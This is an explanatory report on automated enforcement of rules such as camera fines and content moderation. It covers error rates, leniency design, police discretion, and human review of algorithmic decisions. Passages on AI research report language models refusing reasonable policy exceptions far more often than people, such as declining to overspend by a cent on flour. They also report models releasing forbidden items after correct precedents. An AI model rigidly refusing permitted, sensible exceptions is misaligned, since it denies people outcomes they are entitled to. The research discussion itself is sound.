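If the 114,000 fines equal the number of real breaches, software that wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful cases would produce about 208,000 false alarms in the other 208.3 million assessments. Only 35% of the roughly 322,000 fines would then be right, although the supplier could truthfully advertise the software as 99.9% accurate. For 99% of the fines to be right, the software could make no more than one false alarm in about 181,000 lawful cases.

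These are rough figures. The software can assess the same photograph twice, once for a phone and once for a seatbelt. If it had done so every time, there would have been 104.2 million photographs, and a false positive rate of 0.1% per photograph would give a precision of 52%. The number of breaches is also uncertain, because the 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew and leave out breaches that the software missed. Even with these uncertainties, the software could not safely issue fines alone at that error rate.

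The public figures do not include the supplier's actual error rates. In the Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), a member asked the transport minister for the false positive and false negative rates found in testing of the seatbelt system. The minister gave neither and referred the member to the Treasurer.

Base rates also distort precision figures for content moderation. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) judged posts from the social network Bluesky against its policy, then tested AI models on them. They found violations in 2.7% of 1,000 random posts and 83.7% of 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation had already labelled. Gemini 3.5, the best model, had a precision of 0.55 on the random posts and 0.88 on the labelled ones.

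The published figures imply that the model was worse at judging harmless posts among those Bluesky had labelled than in the random sample. It wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the harmless labelled posts, which were presumably the borderline ones, compared with about 1.5% of the harmless random posts. Its precision was still higher on the labelled posts because so few of them were harmless. A supplier's precision figure therefore means little to a buyer who doesn't know how common breaches were in the test. The random sample contained only about 27 violations, so its figures could easily be off by a good deal.

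### Doubt about the facts and doubt about the rule

When a system gives a 60% probability that a driver was using a phone, the doubt may be about the facts or about what the rule covers. The photograph may be too blurred to show whether the object is a phone, or it may clearly show a phone lying on the driver's thigh, leaving doubt about whether that counts as using it. A sharper sensor or a second camera angle would help with the blurred photograph, but the people who wrote the rule have to decide whether a phone on the thigh counts as use.

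A single probability doesn't show whether a case is doubtful because the evidence is unclear or because the rule is. To find out, the designer can ask several people what the picture shows and then whether it shows a breach. If they disagree about the picture, the system needs better evidence or should drop the case. If they agree about the picture but not about the breach, the rule doesn't specify clearly enough what counts as a breach. Sending each such case to a single reviewer would make the outcome depend on who was on shift.

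The Queensland member also asked whether the transport department had any say in the "business rules" that revenue staff use to decide whether an offence has occurred, and what those rules were. The minister replied that his department no longer held such procedures or could not share them. He therefore gave drivers no published account of how the state decides unclear cases.

On Bluesky, doubt about the rule was common among the hardest posts. Majumdar and colleagues measured agreement between their human labellers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.81 over the whole benchmark, but it fell to 0.27 when two of the researchers judged which of two AI models had decided better on posts where the models disagreed. Many of these disputes were over whether a post was rude or acceptable. Some of the doubt may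 have been about the facts, because the labellers saw each post without the conversation around it, and a reply that looks like an insult may be a joke between friends.

### Labels that make a model too harsh

Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and the question those people are asked affects how strict the classifier becomes. To enforce a dress code that bans short skirts, a developer could ask people whether each skirt breaks the code, or ask only whether it is short and have a program treat every "yes" as a breach. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the second method produces more breaches than the first.

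The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a policy for school meals, rules on dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or comments and had two groups of 20 online workers label every item. One group wasn't told about any rule and said whether each feature was present. The researchers counted an item as a breach if a worker had ticked any of the three. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified the answer.

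The factual method produced more breaches under all four codes, although logically the two methods should agree. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, workers who knew they were judging a breach were also less likely to say that the feature was present. When meals were tested individually, the difference between the groups was statistically significant for 38% of them.

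Context explains little of this difference. When the researchers told a third group the context (for instance, that the clothes were for an office or school), its answers still differed from those of the people judging violations. Asking about compliance instead of violation had no significant effect, nor did asking for the verdict before or after the reasons.

Models trained on the factual labels were also harsher. They had higher false positive rates on new items than models trained on direct judgments, and they lost as much accuracy as they would have from discarding at least half of the training data. The models were small by current standards and the workers all came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a modern system or to trained officials. But the harshness is in the labels themselves, so a larger model that learned them perfectly would reproduce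 it.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could hurt someone. Wrongly calling a skirt short only misdescribes it, but wrongly calling it a breach may harm the wearer. If so, C_fp in the threshold formula is higher for people who think they are judging a person. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. The paper also leaves open whether officials should judge first and find reasons afterwards, or establish the facts first.

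If the explanation is right, a designer should ask labellers whether the rule was broken, and should watch for counting leniency twice. If labellers already give people the benefit of the doubt, a threshold of 90.9% would let off more people than a ratio of 10 to 1 was meant to.

### Meta raises its thresholds

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decided to accept more missed violations in return for fewer wrongful removals. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (2025), presented the change as a return to free expression. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of posts a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes.

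The company raised the thresholds of its automated systems and sometimes required several layers of review before removal. It switched off the systems that made too many mistakes and worked on them. It kept searching for illegal and very harmful posts but relied more on users to report milder violations. This is broadly consistent with the formula, because missing a mild violation does less harm.

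The table shows Meta's reports on its mistakes alongside the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, which is the estimated share of all views that went to such posts.

| Period | Mistakes | Violent and graphic content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | 10% to 20% of removals | 0.06% to 0.07% |
| Early 2025 | Halved in the US | About 0.09% |
| Mid-2025 | Down by over 75% in the US | Higher, but no figure given |
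| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19% to 0.20% |
| End of 2025 | Steady, except for a bug that briefly more than doubled false positives | 0.15% to 0.16% |
| Mid-2026 | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20% to 0.21% |

The prevalence of this content roughly tripled, but the thresholds are only part of the reason. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise to changes made to reduce mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the next rise down largely to new training that changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the fall at the end of 2025 down to adjusted detection, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise to world events. Prevalence in most other categories stayed about the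 same, but Social Media Today, a trade publication, still called the company's summary misleading, arguing that reduced enforcement means more harm.

A company that removes fewer posts will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgment is no better, and Meta removed less in many categories in early 2025. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is therefore the fairer measure. It rose from between 80% and 90% at the end of 2024 to about 91% or 92% in mid-2026, a much smaller improvement than "down by over 75%" suggests. The comparison is loose because the 75% figure covers only the United States and the 2024 estimate left out large spam attacks.

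Meta also measures its own accuracy. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of removed posts, and that the measure covers most enforcement actions but not all. For the third quarter of 2025, the company could say that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts, and also that about one in ten removals was wrong. Both figures count the same mistakes, but the second is the one that matters to somebody whose post was removed.

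An enforcer can easily raise its precision by acting on very few cases. In the Bluesky test, the network's existing moderation had a precision of 1.00 on random posts but caught only 12% of the violations. An enforcer should therefore publish an estimate of the violations it misses alongside its precision.

Raising the threshold for enforcement reduces wrongful enforcement but misses more violations. A more accurate classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that newer AI systems caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

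### Classifiers that read the policy

Older classifiers learn their rule in training, so changing the rule requires new labels and more training. Newer ones take the written policy as an input for each decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announces two such models, which reason about a policy the developer supplies. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller one that turns each decision into a yes-or-no question. With a model like these, an agency could amend its rule and enforce the new wording the same day.

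Such a model still has to follow the policy and give the same answer to the same case. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a test in which a model reads several policies at once and scores only if it is right under every one. The safeguard models beat gpt-5-thinking, a larger general model, on this test. The result shows that they can apply several policies to one text, but the test does not measure whether they would decide differently if someone reworded a policy without changing its meaning.

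Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this on models that judge whether an AI agent behaved safely. These models don't judge members of the public, but they do the same task of applying a written policy to a record of conduct. The researchers rewrote a policy in ways that three people certified as equivalent, such as swapping "must not" for "is prohibited from", or gathering the exceptions into a section at the front. They also ran the identical prompt three times to measure how often the verdict changed even when the wording didn't, and subtracted that rate from their results.

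Moving the exceptions changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond this background noise. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, so the policy clearly affected the models' verdicts. The four models in the main test were small and cheap, the kind a platform might use on millions of posts. Rewording caused no extra changes in a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, but its verdicts differed in 6.3% of comparisons between identical runs. The test used far more ambiguous cases than usual, which probably raised that figure, but a public authority would struggle to defend a system in which even a few percent of verdicts depend on the run.

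Detailed policies reduce excessive flagging. Majumdar and colleagues gave models either bare descriptions of Bluesky's categories or a fuller policy with specific rules and exceptions. With the bare descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than people did. The fuller policy roughly halved the flagging. A given model made the same decision on 95% to 96% of posts whatever the level of detail. If that holds for randomly chosen posts, of which only 2.7% were violations, the 4% or 5% of decisions that changed could outnumber all the real violations. Shieldstral, although built to follow whatever policy it receives, flagged 34% of the random posts, and 93% of those flags were wrong.

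A written definition may also change a model's explanation more than its decision. Chance and Chang tested eight models, several of them now old, on 300 posts containing slurs that members of the targeted groups sometimes use among themselves with pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post. None of the models reliably agreed with the community, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their verdicts. Officials should not take a fluent explanation that cites the right definition as proof that the definition determined the outcome.

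A system can use this instability by running each doubtful case under several equivalent wordings of the policy and, if the verdicts differ, abstaining and sending the case to a person. Weng and colleagues list a version of this among the ideas that still need testing. It requires several runs per case, and it would not catch a model that misreads reclaimed slurs the same way every time. Detecting that error requires labels from people who know how the words are used.

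## Building in leniency and exceptions

A speeding fine may be unjust even if the camera recorded the speed correctly and the limit was clear, for example if the driver was taking a sick child to hospital. An automated system can waive that fine only if somebody has decided in advance when it should be lenient and who may ask for further leniency.

### Six ways to be lenient

Designers have six main methods, and each gives up some deterrence or some predictability.

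| Method | Cost in deterrence | Cost in predictability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tolerance band: ignore small breaches | Drivers who know the band can treat its upper edge as the limit | None if the enforcer publishes the band; high if it is secret |
| Warning for a first breach | Everyone gets one free breach, including visitors who never return | Low, once somebody defines "first" |
| Grouping repeated breaches into one | After the first breach in a period, the rest are free | Low, if the period is public |
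| Fines scaled to income | A reduced fine may deter less | The price of a breach differs from person to person |
| Listed exceptions | Some people will claim them falsely | Low, but a good excuse that is not on the list fails |
| Open-ended hardship ground, decided by a person | Weak claims may succeed | High, because the result depends on the official |

Software can apply the first three methods without knowing anything about the driver's circumstances, and the fourth, scaled fines, requires only proof of income. This makes these four methods cheap to run and even-handed but blunt, since a 10 mph tolerance benefits a reckless driver as much as a distracted one. The last two methods depend on why the person broke the rule. Software can apply a listed exception by itself if a database holds the relevant fact, such as an ambulance's registration number. No database records that a private car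 had a sick child in the back, so a person has to consider that excuse.

A secret speeding tolerance deters drivers more than a published one, because they don't know how far over the limit they can go without a penalty. But then only insiders know what limit is actually enforced.

Grouping is easiest to justify for breaches that happen before the first notice arrives. A fine can't change a driver's habits until the driver knows about it. If a car passes the same camera too fast every morning for two weeks and the first letter comes at the end, the later fines punish the driver without deterring anything. Merging them into one does little to weaken deterrence, because it happens only once per driver. A monthly cap like the one in Fresno weakens it more, since somebody who has already paid for July can break the rule again without a further fine until August.

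### California's speed-camera law

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 645* (2023) lets six cities, including Los Angeles and San Francisco, try speed cameras until 2032. It puts most of the rules on leniency and exceptions in the statute, leaving little to the people who configure the cameras.

The city's speed cameras may photograph only vehicles going at least 11 mph over the limit. The city must send warnings instead of fines for the first 60 days of the scheme, and again whenever cameras start work on new streets. After that, a vehicle's first violation at 11 to 15 mph over still brings only a warning. In school zones with a lower limit for school hours, the city may enforce that limit only at set times around the school day.

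The fines are civil penalties. They put no points on the driver's licence and cannot lead to its suspension. They are reduced by 80% for anyone who meets an income test or receives certain public benefits, and by 50% for people who are somewhat better off.

| Speed | Full fine | With 50% off | With 80% off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 to 15 mph over | $50 | $25 | $10 |
| 16 to 25 mph over | $100 | $50 | $20 |
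| 26 mph or more over | $200 | $100 | $40 |
| 100 mph or faster | $500 | $250 | $100 |

The poorest drivers can also do community service instead of paying, or pay in instalments of no more than $25 a month. Only drivers who send in proof of their income or benefits get the reductions. Fines are lower for people on low incomes but no higher for the rich, so a millionaire pays the same $100 as a driver on an average wage.

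The list of exceptions is short. Emergency vehicles are exempt, and so is the owner of a stolen car who sends in a police report. An open-ended ground covers every other excuse. The city must, on request, cancel a fine if "extenuating circumstances" make this right "in the interest of justice".

Leniency provisions can have specification gaps too. Suppose a car's first violation is at 18 mph over the limit and its second is at 12. The second is the car's first violation in the 11 to 15 mph band but not its first overall, so the wording can support either a warning or a fine. The 50% reduction is for people "up to 250 percent above the federal poverty level". This literally means up to three and a half times the poverty level, but the drafters may have meant two and a half times. A programmer who chose the second reading would double the fines of everyone between those two levels.

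The law does not group repeated violations. The city has 15 days to send the first warning, and in that time a commuter who passes one camera at 12 mph over the limit every working day could commit ten more violations, which would cost $500. The law requires cameras that notify the driver immediately when they detect a violation, but this helps only if the driver notices.

Black Lives Matter California, the California Teamsters and ACLU California Action opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Some of the terms may have changed recently, because the legislature sent the governor a bill in August 2026 to amend the section that contains the warning rules, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1279* (2026).

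### What happened in San Francisco

San Francisco was the first city to use the law. Its transport agency, SFMTA, switched on cameras at 12 sites in March 2025 and had all 33 working by June. It began issuing fines on 5 August.

SFMTA measured the cameras' effect on speeding by laying pneumatic tubes across the road before and after it installed them. *Our Speed Cameras are Working* (SFMTA, 2025) gives the first results, from 15 of the sites, and *One Year in, Speeding is Down by 79%* (SFMTA, 2026) gives the next. The latest results are in *18 months in, San Francisco’s speed camera pilot proves effective* (Lindsey, 2026) and *More Evidence San Francisco's Enforcement Cameras Reduce Speeding* (Rudick, 2026).

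| After | Fall in speeding by 10 mph or more | Vehicles or owners with one notice and no second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 72% | Two-thirds |
| 1 year | 79% | 65% |
| 18 months | 84% | 63% |

Most notices from San Francisco's speed cameras were warnings, which cost drivers nothing. The city sent out 260,142 warnings and 16,555 fines from June to August 2025. The 60-day warning period was over by September, but about five in six notices from September to December were still warnings, with nearly 500,000 warnings and more than 93,000 fines (Madden, 2026, *SF speed cameras are slowing drivers down, SFMTA reports*).

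Speeding fell steeply under a system that mostly issued warnings, charged low fines and ignored speeds up to 10 mph over the limit. The tolerance does not seem to have led drivers to travel 10 mph above the limit. Before the cameras, average speeds were above the limit at 12 of the 15 sites. Six months later, they had dropped by about 4 mph and were below the limit at all 15.

Nobody tested a harsher version alongside this one, so the figures can't show how much the leniency reduced deterrence, only that plenty remained. They also come from the agency that runs the cameras and cover only the camera sites. Lindsey, writing for Walk San Francisco, which campaigned for the cameras, mentions a University of California, Berkeley, analysis that found drivers also slow down beyond those sites.

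The agency's claim that a single notice is enough for most drivers, which Rudick quotes, has weaker support. Some of the drivers with only one notice may never have passed a camera again. The share with no second notice will also tend to shrink over time, as drivers have more chances to get one. City of Oakland's *Oakland speed cameras significantly slow drivers down, report finds* gives a lower figure for the second city to use the law, where 51% of vehicles with one fine did not get another. About 58% of Oakland's fines went to addresses outside the city, so many of those drivers may have been passing through. To isolate the effect of a warning, a city could randomly send first-time offenders either a warning or a fine, then compare how often each group speeds again.

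The leniency probably does the most harm when it applies to the worst drivers. Rudick reports that New York's cameras left a group of "super speeders" who ignore their fines and keep speeding. California's scheme cannot take away such drivers' licences, because its camera fines carry no points. Legislators are working on a separate bill to deal with these drivers.

### How Florida's officers use their discretion

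The traditional alternative to writing leniency into a statute is to let an officer decide at the roadside. *Police Discretion and Public Safety* (Goncalves and Mello, 2025) studies officers of the Florida Highway Patrol, who often depart from the official fines.

In Florida, the fine rises by $75 when a driver reaches 10 mph over the limit. More than a third of the Florida Highway Patrol's speeding tickets are for exactly 9 mph over, and fewer than 1% are for 8 or 10. Drivers don't control their speed that precisely. Officers catch them going faster and write down 9 as a favour. About a quarter of the officers almost never do this, so a driver's fine depends partly on which officer makes the stop.

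Goncalves and Mello turned this into a measure of each officer's strictness:

strictness = 1 − (share of the officer's other tickets written for exactly 9 mph over)

"Other" means that the calculation leaves out the driver under study, whose own conduct would otherwise affect the score. The researchers then compared drivers ticketed in the same county, in the same month and on the same kind of shift by officers of different strictness. The data covered 1.7 million tickets from 2007 to 2016. Officers choose whom to stop, which could have biased the comparison, but stricter officers did not write noticeably more tickets or stop drivers with worse records.

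A harsh fine, about $125 more than a lenient one, reduced the chance of another traffic offence within a year by 1.6 percentage points. It may also have reduced the chance of a crash by 0.2 to 0.3 points, though this estimate is less certain. If officers had given everyone in the sample the harsh fine, the reoffending rate would have been 2.2% lower.

About half of that improvement would come from the higher fines themselves. The other half would come about because officers had been lenient with the drivers whom a harsh fine would have influenced most, and had given harsh fines to drivers who were likelier to reoffend whatever they paid. A safety-minded officer should do the opposite. But the officers' pattern fits the common idea that it is fair for the worst drivers to get the worst penalties, and Goncalves and Mello do not say that the officers were wrong.

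Officers may be lenient for less admirable reasons than fairness. Goncalves and Mello think the best explanation for the discounts is that officers dislike going to court. A harsh fine raised the share of drivers who contested the ticket in court by 11 percentage points, from 26%, and officers are expected to attend those hearings. Goncalves and Mello also cite evidence, including their own 2021 article, of racial bias in who gets a discount. The California statute gives bias as a reason for using cameras, citing the "well-documented disparate impact on communities of color" of traditional enforcement.

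Both sides of the argument over discretion can use this research. A legislature might gladly accept a difference in reoffending as small as 2.2% in return for more humane enforcement. But Florida officers gave the discount to over a third of ticketed drivers, not only those with good reasons, and apparently often to save themselves a day in court. The study measured how much this habit reduced safety, but not how much good an officer does by sparing somebody in a real emergency.

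### Whether language models make sensible exceptions

Allowing exceptions for any kind of hardship takes staff time because somebody has to read each excuse. A language model could read them all, if its judgment were good enough.

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people and 13 models six situations in which following a policy had a bad result. Each situation had ten versions, ranging from a trivial departure from the policy to a large one. People were often willing to make an exception.

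| Situation | People who made the exception |
| --- | --- |
| A friend wants flour for a birthday cake and said to pay at most $10; it costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
| The light is red, and somebody ahead has fainted on the pavement | 83.3% |
| A family earns $1 too much for welfare benefits | 79.1% |
| A shop accepts returns only in original condition; the shirt arrived torn | 72.7% |
| A delivery address is 0.01 miles outside the delivery area | 59.6% |
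| A delivery address is 15 miles outside the delivery area | 9.4% |

The models mostly refused, and the size of the departure made little difference. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, Anthropic's Claude models in 58, Meta's Llama models in 55 and Google's Gemini models in 48. Even when told to weigh consequences, GPT-4o would not buy the flour, because the friend might be upset about the extra cent. Asking models to reason step by step helped only slightly.

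Fine-tuning models on people's decisions together with their explanations worked better. Fifty examples were enough to bring OpenAI models closer to human judgment, including in situations unlike the training examples. Examples with only a yes or no helped less, which suggests that the models needed to learn which reasons count.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and not all of their refusals were mistakes. An official who pays benefits to a family $1 over the limit is probably breaking the law, and a system that did so for every such family would only have moved the limit. The torn shirt is different because the policy exists to stop customers from returning clothes they have damaged, and applying it to a shirt the company damaged does not serve that purpose. A public authority that trains a model on people's decisions should therefore first decide which exceptions it has the power to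 make. Training on those decisions also risks teaching the model to copy any biases in them.

Rigidity may look more like a virtue in the courtroom. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that two other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The case was an appeal by a general convicted of helping an army that committed war crimes. In one version he was remorseful and had worked for reconciliation, and in the other he had publicly ridiculed the tribunal. His character was legally irrelevant. Half of the judges received a precedent supporting the conviction, and half received one supporting reversal.

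The judges tended to favour the sympathetic general and gave the precedent less weight than the law required. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored his character, as law students had done in another run of the experiment. Posner and Saran found similar results in many other models. They leave open whether this makes the model a better or worse judge, since legal scholars have long disagreed about whether good judges sometimes depart from the law.

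The contrast between judges and models does not always hold. A follow-up by the same team, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), repeated a different experiment that varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. Neither the human judges nor GPT favoured the more sympathetic party.

Whether an automated enforcer should ignore sympathetic facts depends on what the law makes relevant. Ignoring them was correct in the war crimes case. But under California's "extenuating circumstances" ground, the official must consider them, and a model that dismissed them would misapply the statute. One remedy is to write the grounds for leniency into the policy, so that a model that follows rules closely will apply them too.

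*SafePyramid* (2026) tested models on written content policies and found that most did worse once the policies contained exceptions and conditions. Having the models judge one rule at a time helped a good deal, raising the average score of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model from 23.6% to 52.4%. The strongest general models gained less because they were better at handling a whole policy at once.

The second problem is that one exception can lead to others. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) examines models that decide which items in a queue to release. Some allowed items look like forbidden ones. In the affected models, correctly releasing one of these made the model more likely to release a forbidden item later. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect and worked better than repeating the rule. The study tested models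 small enough to run on a user's own device, but a cautious designer could easily give any model each request for leniency separately, with the established facts stated beside it and no record of earlier decisions.

### The right to be an exception

In all of these methods, the enforcer chooses whether to offer leniency. Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that people are sometimes entitled to it. A data-driven rule is one that software learns from past cases, such as a score that predicts whether a borrower will repay.

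They start from the fact that developers build and test such rules on averages, so a rule can be very accurate overall and still be wrong for a particular person. Nobody can list these people in advance. If developers could, they would correct the rule. The errors also repeat. An applicant whom one employer misjudges may impress the next, but if every employer uses the same software, it may reject that applicant everywhere.

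Cen and Raghavan conclude that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule fits the person it is applied to. Before harming someone, the decision-maker must check that the person is not an exception, and must check more carefully when the harm would be greater. A quick check is enough when little is at stake. When the harm would be serious, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception until there is enough evidence otherwise. The person does not have to prove that the rule is wrong in their case. As a legal parallel, Cen and Raghavan cite a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences, holding that a court must consider the individual offender before imposing such a penalty.

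A system may be unable to observe a fact that matters, which is one of the sources of exceptions that Cen and Raghavan describe. This problem affects data-driven rules, such as a classifier that looks for phones in photographs, as well as rules set by officials, such as speed limits. A speed camera, for example, can't detect why a driver is hurrying. On their scale, a $50 fine without licence points might need only a free and easy way to ask for cancellation. Before suspending a licence, an official should look for unusual circumstances even if the driver hasn't raised any. The threshold formula also supports taking more care before a suspension, because it requires more certainty when a wrongful penalty does more harm.

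One objection to individual leniency is that it is unequal, whereas a rigid rule at least treats everyone's excuse the same. Florida's discounts depended on which officer made the stop, and evidence suggests that they also depended on race. Leniency for hardship also favours people who know they can ask for it and can write a persuasive letter. In Fresno, wealthy households were among those who complained most about their fines.

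An enforcer can make leniency equal without being rigid. It can publish its tolerance and its grounds for cancellation, record the reason for each exception, and let outsiders check who benefits. The Florida discounts were hard to check because officers hid them by recording false speeds, and it took data on 1.7 million tickets to study them. If officials keep cancelling fines for the same reason, such as giving way to an ambulance, the enforcer can add that reason to its listed exceptions, so that people who never thought to write in benefit too.

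California's law partly achieves this. Each city must report how many fines it dismissed at each stage of review and how many notices went to poor drivers and to each postal district, and must analyse the effects by race and income. But the law does not expressly require cities to break down dismissals by income, district or reason. A city could therefore report that it spread its notices fairly across neighbourhoods without revealing that it cancelled mainly those sent to richer residents.

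Auditors would also have to work quickly because the law, to protect drivers' privacy, generally requires cities to destroy photographs within 60 days of closing a case and administrative records within 120. A city could keep the evidence about its leniency and still destroy the rest if it recorded the outcome, reason and district of every request, without names or number plates.

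## Human review before a penalty is issued

Many automated enforcement systems only propose a penalty, and a person approves or rejects it before the notice goes out. In Queensland, two groups of staff check the photographs the software flags and reject most of them. In Bath, the council's policy promised a check, but the Knights were still fined when a camera mistook the writing on a pedestrian's sweater for their number plate. A promise of human review is therefore little guide to how many mistakes reviewers will catch.

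### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer can correct factual errors, such as an empty seat flagged as an "unbelted passenger", and can supply context. New York lets drivers use a bus lane to pick up or drop off a passenger quickly, or to avoid an emergency vehicle. According to a City of New York report, the city's cameras record video, and trained operators watch it before issuing a violation, because the system has to distinguish these lawful uses from illegal ones.

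A reviewer's hardest job is to notice when a penalty would not serve the purpose of the rule. Suppose a burst water main has flooded the ordinary lane and a driver uses the bus lane to get around it. No listed exception covers this, but a fine would not help the buses. Reviewers can drop the case only if the agency allows it. If they are told only to confirm that the plate is legible and the car is over the line, they will approve the fine even if they think it is absurd.

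The evidence reviewers see matters as much as their authority. They need a clear, uncropped image to check the facts. To check the context, they usually also need to see the seconds before and after the alleged breach, which a single photograph leaves out.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

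Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by hiring somebody to approve everything. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and most of the research he reviews finds that they don't. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrule algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, but typically to detain people whom the algorithm would have released. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

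None of the policies defines "meaningful" human review, and the usual ways of achieving it have a poor record. In some experiments, explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. Training reduces deference to the algorithm but does not eliminate it. Green traces the problem to agencies adopting an algorithm because it outperforms their staff, then asking the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the decision themselves.

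Green also objects that oversight protects the wrong people. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Green thinks the chief and the suppliers were more responsible than the investigators, because they had chosen to use a system that the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes that agencies be required to prove that oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would first justify using an algorithm for the decision. It would then test the planned oversight in experiments, ideally with members of the public first and then with the staff who will do the job. It would publish the results, and an accountable body would have to approve the system before the agency could use it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city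 departments cannot use without the council's approval. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff respond to the algorithm.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge can't check such a prediction when making the decision, but a camera reviewer can often see that a seat is empty. Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His conclusion that people generally cannot oversee algorithms may therefore be too pessimistic for simple visual checks. But his proposal is supported by the fact that results vary between tasks, since an agency can't know how well its reviewers will do until it tests them.

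### When people defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a more favourable view of AI.

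A reviewer's screen should make rejecting a case no more work than approving it. Some of the agencies in Green's survey require staff to give a written reason and get a supervisor's approval before they override an algorithm. If a camera office did the same, a reviewer could approve a fine with one click but would have to write an explanation and get a supervisor to agree before rejecting it. The experiment suggests that more innocent drivers would then get fines.

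Time pressure makes reviewers more likely to defer to the system. According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), a paper about diagnosis, automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. New York City's red-light, speed and bus-lane cameras issue more than 40,000 violations a day, NBC New York reports. The city's transport department says a person reviews every one, but it would not say how many reviewers it has. At one minute each, 40,000 reviews would take 667 hours, enough to occupy about 95 people for seven hours a day.

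Researchers disagree about how common automation bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by hurrying. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Checking thousands of similar photographs to meet a quota is also probably closer to the online workers' task than to a doctor's.

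The remedies are uncertain. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* recommends showing the system's confidence and an explanation that the reviewer has to evaluate, but the experiments Green cites found that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested oversight by people who knew an AI was usually but not always right, and the researchers concluded that it is hard to help such people meaningfully.

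A more promising method, according to Green, is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. A person reviewing camera footage could decide whether the driver broke a rule before learning what the software had flagged.

### What EU law requires

European law relies on human oversight despite these doubts. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A fine has legal effects. The most important exception for public authorities is that EU or national law can authorise fully automated decisions if it also provides suitable safeguards. A separate directive sets similar limits for criminal law enforcement.

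The British regulator advises that Article 22 still applies if a human has merely "rubber-stamped" an automated decision. Green quotes guidance from European data protection regulators that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Reviewers need the authority and competence to change the result, and they must consider all the relevant information.

Some of the guidance also treats frequent agreement with the machine as a sign that the review is not genuine. Green objects that an algorithm that needs constant correction should be improved or withdrawn. Agreement is also a poor measure of a reviewer, because someone who carefully checks very accurate software will agree with it nearly every time.

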